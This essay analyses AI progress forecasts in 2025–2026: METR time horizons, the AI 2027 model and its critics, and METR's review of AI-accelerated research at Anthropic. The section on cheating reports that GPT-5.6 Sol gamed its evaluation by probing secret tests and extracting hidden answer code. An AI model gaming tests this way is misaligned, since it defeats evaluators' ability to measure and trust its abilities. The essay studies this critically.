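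In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while outside estimates put it on trend on Epoch's version. Todd considered four explanations for the apparent jump: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating, AI learning skills that carry over to much longer tasks, and AI speeding up Anthropic's research. He found the first two most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large.

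Todd also said in advance that Mythos's 80% time horizon should be around six hours if the model was as far ahead as Anthropic's index implied. METR measured three hours and six minutes. That was still about double the previous best, so the result weakened the case for a sharp acceleration but did not rule out a smaller one.

To look for a real break in the trend, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early data, compared their predictions with later results, then added one more data point and repeated the test. It judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also checked whether dropping a single observation, or a short stretch of data, could change which curve performed best. It prepared the data in four ways, partly because more frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is.

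Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon. On the fourth, WeirdML V2, a straight line predicted best. Models taking that test have five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that companies haven't focused on in training. The test also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of slope would be hard to detect. Still, the other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. The acceleration looks real in those fields, but it may not extend to other kinds of work.

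### Tests that run out, and models that cheat

A time horizon is only as reliable as the tasks used to measure it. The longest task in METR's suite takes a person about 30 hours, according to Todd. When a model succeeds at most of the hard tasks, there are few failures left from which to estimate the limit of its ability.

The measurement was already unreliable before that point. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a 50% horizon of four hours and 49 minutes, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. So whether Opus 4.5 was a leap forward depended on the success rate used. The upper end of the uncertainty range was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a lack of test data.

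The gap between the two horizons also means that the model's success rate fell only slowly as tasks got longer, so small changes in performance move the horizon a lot. These figures imply a β of about 0.58 in METR's logistic formula. If the model's odds of success on every task had been one and a half times as high, its 50% horizon would have doubled.

Cheating caused a bigger problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted such attempts.

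| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Counting the tasks Sol cheated on as failures may understate its ability, because it might have solved some of them honestly. Leaving them out removes several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for something other than the intended work.

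Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about a year and a half at one doubling every four months. The scoring rule alone could therefore move a forecaster's date by that much. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Mythos. METR considers none of the figures robust, and it relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That was a sensible way to assess the model, but the judgment can't be used to test the trend because it partly assumes the trend holds.

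### The faster-than-exponential curves in AI 2027

The AI 2027 forecasters gave substantial weight, roughly 40–45%, to the possibility that time horizons grow faster than exponentially even without help from AI in research. They wanted to know when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI company's programming much faster and more cheaply than its best engineers. In this version of the model, the 80% horizon starts at 15 minutes in 2025 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take

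4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

This can never exceed 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite.

titotal objected that the 45 months don't depend on the starting point. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years, the higher of the two forecasters' thresholds, takes 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, takes only eight months longer. The model also treated the 10% as exact, although few inputs affected the result more.

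The available data also did not support this curve over others. titotal fitted it and another accelerating curve, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven results. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 the first gives an infinite horizon and the second gives one of a few months. titotal then drew six curves that someone could plausibly defend and calculated when each would reach the forecasters' two thresholds.

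| Assumption | Horizon of 1.5 months | Horizon of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's curve, with AI speeding up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The faster rate of 2024–25 continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth gradually accelerates | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

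Later measurements have ruled out the two fastest curves. In May 2026 the best 80% horizon METR had measured was about three hours, far below a month and a half. METR's long-run trend of doubling every seven months was too slow, since it would have raised the horizon from 15 minutes to only 54 minutes in 13 months. The curve that levels off at ten hours is still possible.

The results still can't show whether growth is exponential or faster. If the horizon had doubled every 4.5 months, it would have grown from 15 minutes in April 2025 to an hour and 51 minutes in May 2026. If each doubling had instead taken 10% less time than the one before, with no extra speed-up from AI research, it would have reached two hours and 21 minutes. The measured horizon was above both, and the difference between the two projections is small compared with the uncertainty of a single measurement. Yet by January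 2029 the projection with a constant doubling time reaches about 256 hours, while the one with shrinking doubling times becomes infinite.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and the others who built the model agreed that many different curves fit the data, but they rejected the nanosecond objection. They argued that how hard it is to double the horizon depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, which would shift the whole curve later. Their reply makes the curve more sensible, but it doesn't explain why each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last instead of 5% or 20%.

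They defended faster-than-exponential growth with two arguments. First, METR measures horizons by how long tasks take people, so an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, exponential growth can't describe the whole trend, because it would keep the horizon finite. Second, they argued that very long tasks mostly require the same skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that can handle a thousand-year project should need little extra ability for a two-thousand-year one.

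titotal doubts that long tasks get easier in this way. An amateur can do a week's programming job by following tutorials, whereas a year-long job needs someone with years of experience, and AI has fewer examples of long projects to learn from. A commenter on Todd's article made a similar point: a junior developer who becomes good at tasks lasting several weeks isn't automatically ready to plan and lead a project lasting years. The authors' first argument makes acceleration at some point fairly likely, if AI can outperform people at every length. It doesn't establish that the acceleration has started or how strong it is.

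titotal also found a plain mistake by running the model backwards. It implied that AI research had been progressing much faster in 2025 than in 2022 because of help from AI, although one of the forecasters had put the benefit at only 3–30%. The authors traced this to a programming error and paid titotal $500. Correcting the mistakes titotal had found delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by about nine months. After they had also dealt with another critic's points and made some small improvements of their own, Lifland's median in the simpler version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. His chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

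titotal concludes that people shouldn't base life decisions on models like this. The authors reply that the alternative is intuition, which nobody can check for programming errors. Both sides favour plans that would work under very different timelines.

### Why forecasters still extrapolate

Experts who rely on judgement have made errors at least as large. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Experts may rely on the same information, follow one another or have a stake in the result, and their past accuracy is often hard to check. By contrast, anyone can test extrapolation on past data. Even so, Farmer and Lafond recommend using it alongside expert opinion.

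Some AI forecasts would also have been more accurate if the forecasters had trusted the trend more. Cotra would have come closer if she had used the rate measured for image classifiers instead of the slower rate she assumed for AI in general. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected METR's 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but Mythos nearly reached that within three weeks of the survey's start. Assuming that the horizon doubles every four months would have given a forecast of about 6.4 hours for the same date.

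These cases are too few to show how often a simple trend beats an expert, and trends that last become famous while many others are forgotten. Still, they suggest that a forecaster should start from the trend and depart from it only for a specific reason. In 1975 Moore did better than his own trend line because he identified which source of growth was running out and estimated how much it could still contribute. Someone who expects AI to slow down around 2028 for lack of chips or electricity can make the same kind of argument by estimating how much of the recent growth came from each and how much more is available.

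## How forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

Since April 2025, the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates later by several years and then earlier again. By November 2026, its forecasters expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. They publish more of their reasoning than most forecasters do, so outsiders can check what prompted each change.

### From AI 2027 to August 2026

Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working on *AI 2027*, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group kept the scenario in 2027 because he still thought that was the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the most likely year comes before the median. His co-authors' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested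 reading the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed, which leaves roughly a one-in-five chance of anything faster.

The table follows the group's dates from there. They are medians unless it says otherwise.

| Forecast | Automation of coding | Superhuman AI researcher | Broader milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, *AI 2027* | Lifland: August 2027 | – | Kokotajlo: intelligence explosion in 2028 |
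| The same model, corrected | Lifland: November 2029 | – | – |
| December 2025, new model | Lifland: mid-2032 | – | – |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 | Kokotajlo: end of 2028; Lifland: about 2030 | – |
| November 2026 | – | All authors: probably during 2027 | All authors: 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 |

Lifland's first two dates come from the simpler version of the *AI 2027* model. The change between them came mostly from fixing mistakes and answering critics, and had little to do with news about AI. The coding milestone also changed from the superhuman coder to the automated coder, which is arguably easier to reach, so the move to 2032 was probably larger than the difference in dates.

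Early results seemed to support a delay. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the 21 months from the scenario's publication to January 2027 would become 32, and the rapid progress that the scenario places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Leaving aside any help from AI, they expected progress to be slower still because growth in training compute and staff would slow. Their 65% estimate depended on grouping related predictions. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they considered this a worse guide.

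By August the group put the pace at 70–90%, and Lifland's median for automated coding was two and a half years earlier than in December. Lifland and colleagues wrote that their dates had moved only slightly earlier since their previous update, so most of the shift must have happened by April.

Part of the evidence came from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated how much faster AI let them code. In seven months, their estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 times their speed without AI. The gain in speed therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly because colleagues he respected thought growth was slower.

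The August forecasts used three methods to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. All three gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Less than three months later, the group replaced these forecasts with ones that gave much earlier dates.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The group's main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

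METR measured improvement with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese press report on METR's findings, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval doesn't include uncertainty about how to estimate the difficulty of the tests. When METR varied its assumptions about difficulty, the estimated ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

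Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They might have overestimated the acceleration if progress on tasks with checkable answers doesn't carry over to messier work, or if Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. They might have underestimated it if the index misses some of the models' practical effects, or if the newest growth rates continue to rise.

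Some of the acceleration was visible only in models that Anthropic had not released. METR's data included several of these models, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that this is why METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model. From public models alone, one could still argue that there had been a single jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate.

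The cause of the acceleration was harder to establish. METR was confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. One Anthropic researcher said that coding and starting an experiment used to take him a day or two, and that with AI's help he now tries ideas he would once have skipped. Some researchers there give AI agents ten ideas at a time to implement and test. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other causes had probably contributed a lot in late 2025.

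Readers can't check that guess properly. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The benchmark trend is public, but the estimates of algorithmic progress and the figures for important research inputs are not. Even the full evidence allowed several interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed among themselves. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster.

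Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in how investors saw its progress. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR does not take payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Its judgement is therefore better evidence than a company's own claim, but outsiders can't see the data it is based on.

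### How the report moved the date

Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it had been historically. One gets roughly this figure by giving AI four-fifths of the increase from 1 to 1.9:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The result is sensitive to both inputs. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be 1.24 if the total acceleration were 1.3, and 2.6 if it were 3. If AI caused only half of an acceleration of 1.9, its contribution would be 1.45.

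Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 is a much larger effect than making employees work 1.7 times as fast, because labour is only one input to research. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI doesn't speed up overall progress this much until about April 2027, so the forecasters describe the real speed-up as five months ahead of the scenario. In August they had estimated that progress was slower than the scenario predicted. Both estimates could be true if AI helps research more at a given level of ability than they had assumed, so the larger speed-up doesn't mean that AI's abilities were also five months ahead.

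The speed-up was unlikely under their model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the group's, the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was less than 4%. Each of the model's simulations draws a value for every uncertain input and projects AI progress from there. To see what such a speed-up implied, the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate for November. In those, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

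The remaining simulations reach the milestone early because, in most of them, AI already has good research taste in September 2026, typically about as good as the median researcher's, and then speeds up its own development further. The date moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, because going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of the simulations they had kept.

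Filtering is a standard way to update a model, but it treats the speed-up as accurately measured. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7, then reads a report that is five times as likely to appear if the speed-up is that large as if it is smaller. Her probability should rise to about 17%, or to about 45% if the report is twenty times as likely. She could reasonably go further if she decides that her original 4% came from a bad model. The AI Futures Project's forecasters looked for mistakes in their model but reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

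They also used several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Model filtered to match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| AI's contribution to research per index point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
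| Employees' reported productivity keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

A simple model by Tom Davidson also gives 2027 if a software-only singularity happens. The methods agree fairly well, but most rely on information from Anthropic, so they will tend to be wrong together if that company's recent progress is a poor guide to the next year.

The second row is particularly useful because it depends on the recent pace continuing, whether or not AI caused the acceleration or will cause more. But it also requires an estimate of how research taste improves as benchmark scores rise, and taste is much harder to measure than success on a coding problem.

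### Experiments and reported productivity

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) questions how much of the acceleration came from AI. He had largely supported METR's findings in an explainer, but changed his mind over the next two weeks.

His first doubt about the cause is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the computing power that Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli used a model by Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and estimated that if this experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any additional help from AI. He considers faster growth extremely likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to let them run more experiments.

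This would change the forecast as well as the explanation. An acceleration that depends on buying chips faster lasts only as long as a company can keep doing so, whereas better AI might keep speeding up research without much more spending. But the two causes are hard to separate. If Anthropic bought more experimental compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then the extra experiments were partly due to AI too.

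Tadepalli also doubts what Anthropic's employees say about their own productivity. In informal Slack polls, they reported working up to 12 times as fast with the newest model. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, but Tadepalli had used a more cautious factor of seven in his explainer, which was enough to make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast in Greenblatt's model.

He now thinks that even a sevenfold speedup is implausible, because it would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up its best AI. The 98% figure fits a rule in which making researchers seven times as fast is as useful as having 7² = 49 times as many of them, presumably because larger teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. Under that rule, a company with the AI could lose 48 of every 49 researchers and still progress as fast as it would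 with all of them and no AI.

OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question and estimates from their answers that the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this is equivalent to researchers working about 1.3 times as fast, which agrees with the rule above, since √(1/0.6) ≈ 1.3. In Greenblatt's model, that makes overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The comparison leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave, but that model is a reasonable baseline because it came out in late 2025, when Anthropic's acceleration was beginning. A greater problem is that OpenAI's researchers may benefit less from AI than Anthropic's do.

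Other surveys also suggest that people's answers depend on what they are asked. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users earlier that year, the median participant reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value, possibly because they knew of research showing that people overestimate how much AI helps them. Tadepalli suspects that asking for a multiple encourages high answers, since someone who says "12 times" might hesitate to claim to be 1,100% more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* promises, in the rest of its title, to radically shorten timelines if the claim is true, and asks Anthropic to publish the question and say how long people spent answering it.

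Tadepalli's figures account for only part of the acceleration. If the effects multiply, 1.24 from experiments and 1.12 from faster researchers come to about 1.4, well short of METR's 1.9. He expects the true benefit from AI to be slightly higher than OpenAI's survey implies. Either something else contributed, or the acceleration was near the bottom of METR's range. His argument gives good reason to doubt the 80%, but less reason to doubt that progress became faster.

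He also points to Google DeepMind, which he and others had stopped regarding as a leading developer. If AI's help with research now decided which company was ahead, a company with weaker internal models should have fallen further behind. Instead, DeepMind narrowed the gap in publicly released models with Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. A company with ample money and chips could also catch up for a while even if AI were greatly helping its rivals, so this is fairly weak evidence about the cause of Anthropic's progress.

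### From AI research to superintelligence

Tadepalli's broadest objection is that METR studied AI's contribution to AI research, so even perfectly accurate figures would have little bearing on how quickly a superhuman AI researcher would lead to top-expert-dominating AI. People who expect that step to be slow usually argue that developers will struggle to collect the data AI needs in other fields. Tadepalli finds this plausible but says he hasn't studied it enough to take a firm position.

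The November forecast depends heavily on how quickly top-expert-dominating AI follows a superhuman AI researcher. Suppose the researcher has a 70% chance of arriving before 2028. For top-expert-dominating AI to have a 35–65% chance by the same date, it would have to follow before 2028 in 50–93% of the cases where the researcher arrives by then. If the researcher arrives in mid-2027, that leaves about six months.

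The AI Futures Project expects automated researchers to reach superintelligence quickly, though in August it had revised its model in a way that lowered the chance of a very fast takeoff. The revision added a delay, because software improvements help only after a company has trained a system that uses them. METR's report gave the forecasters better evidence that the first milestone is close, but hardly any that the second will follow within months.

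### Overdue updates and overreactions

Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) that forecasts should move earlier, but he wondered why people had waited. He changed his own forecasts only slightly after METR's report because he had already made larger changes. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

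Much of the evidence was public before November. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5. A figure of 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 followed. A reader who trusted those figures should have found 1.9 only mildly surprising.

There were also reasons to wait. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they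 might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders could not know how close to two the company's own estimate was.

Forecasters also had grounds to distrust Anthropic's interpretation of its data. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed the questions. It was reasonable to give the company's claims limited weight in September and more once METR had examined the data. But forecasts moved by several years in November, which suggests that many forecasters had given the earlier figures almost no weight.

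Mowshowitz says that others updated too late, but he also worries that some are now going too far and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had built something close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. He advises against both plans that need more time than this and plans that fail if superintelligence takes longer.

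Tadepalli makes the related complaint that people's updates are "suspiciously asymmetric". Some people wrote that METR's findings had made them feel physically ill. But a strong reaction to one report is not necessarily a sign of bias. If a coherent forecaster gives a 4% chance to a finding that would move her average date two years earlier, she should expect to move it about one month later in the other 96% of cases. These small changes are harder to notice, and forecasters rarely write about them.

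Bias would be more likely if forecasters moved their dates earlier after bad news but didn't move them later after reassuring news. OpenAI's survey and DeepMind's recovery can both be used to check for this. Someone who moved a date by years because of METR's report should be able to say how many weeks or months later these results moved it.

### Forecasts that moved less

Erdil spoke to Patel about three weeks after METR published its findings, and his median forecast for full automation was still 2040. This may be reasonable, since he doubts that automated research will lead to an intelligence explosion, and METR's data can't settle that question. METR found no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it changed its view of them several times during the investigation and has little confidence in the result.

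The forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel had also changed little by spring 2026, when the median forecast for AGI was 2050. The panel answered half a year before METR's report, so its answers don't show whether it found the new evidence convincing.

OpenAI also kept its schedule. In November, The Indian Express's coverage of METR's report still gave March 2028 as the company's public goal for an AI researcher that can advance deep learning. That is later than most of the AI Futures Project's methods produced for a superhuman AI researcher, although OpenAI's date is a goal rather than a forecast, and the two organizations define these systems differently.

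The AI users in METR's survey expected progress to slow down. They estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The gain (the part above 1) had more than tripled in a year, but they expected it to grow by only half in the next. Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, which applies to coding speed rather than value, would multiply the gain by more than five in a year.

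### How much of the change was justified?

The AI Futures Project's switch to later dates in 2025 was reasonable given what it knew. A programming error had made its previous dates too early, and the first comparison with real events suggested that progress was slower than its scenario had predicted. Its return to earlier dates in 2026 also followed evidence, including a rapid rise in the coding uplift that employees reported, though their answers were a poor measure of the uplift's size.

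The November revision went further than the faster pace alone would justify. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher had been around 2030, roughly three and a half years away. At 1.9 times the pace, the same progress would take a little under two years, until autumn 2028. That date is probably too early, because his August forecast already assumed some acceleration, so the remaining progress would have taken more than three and a half years at the historical pace. To reach 2027, he also has to believe that AI was closer to the milestone than he had thought in August, or that progress will accelerate further.

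Both are possible. Anthropic's unreleased models were ahead of its public ones, and METR saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more to research on its own. But the public has the least evidence for these parts of the argument. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its rate of progress. It may help outsiders judge the 80% estimate, although the company still doesn't intend to reveal exactly what is driving the speed-up. The delivery dates and abilities of its next few models will be easier to check.
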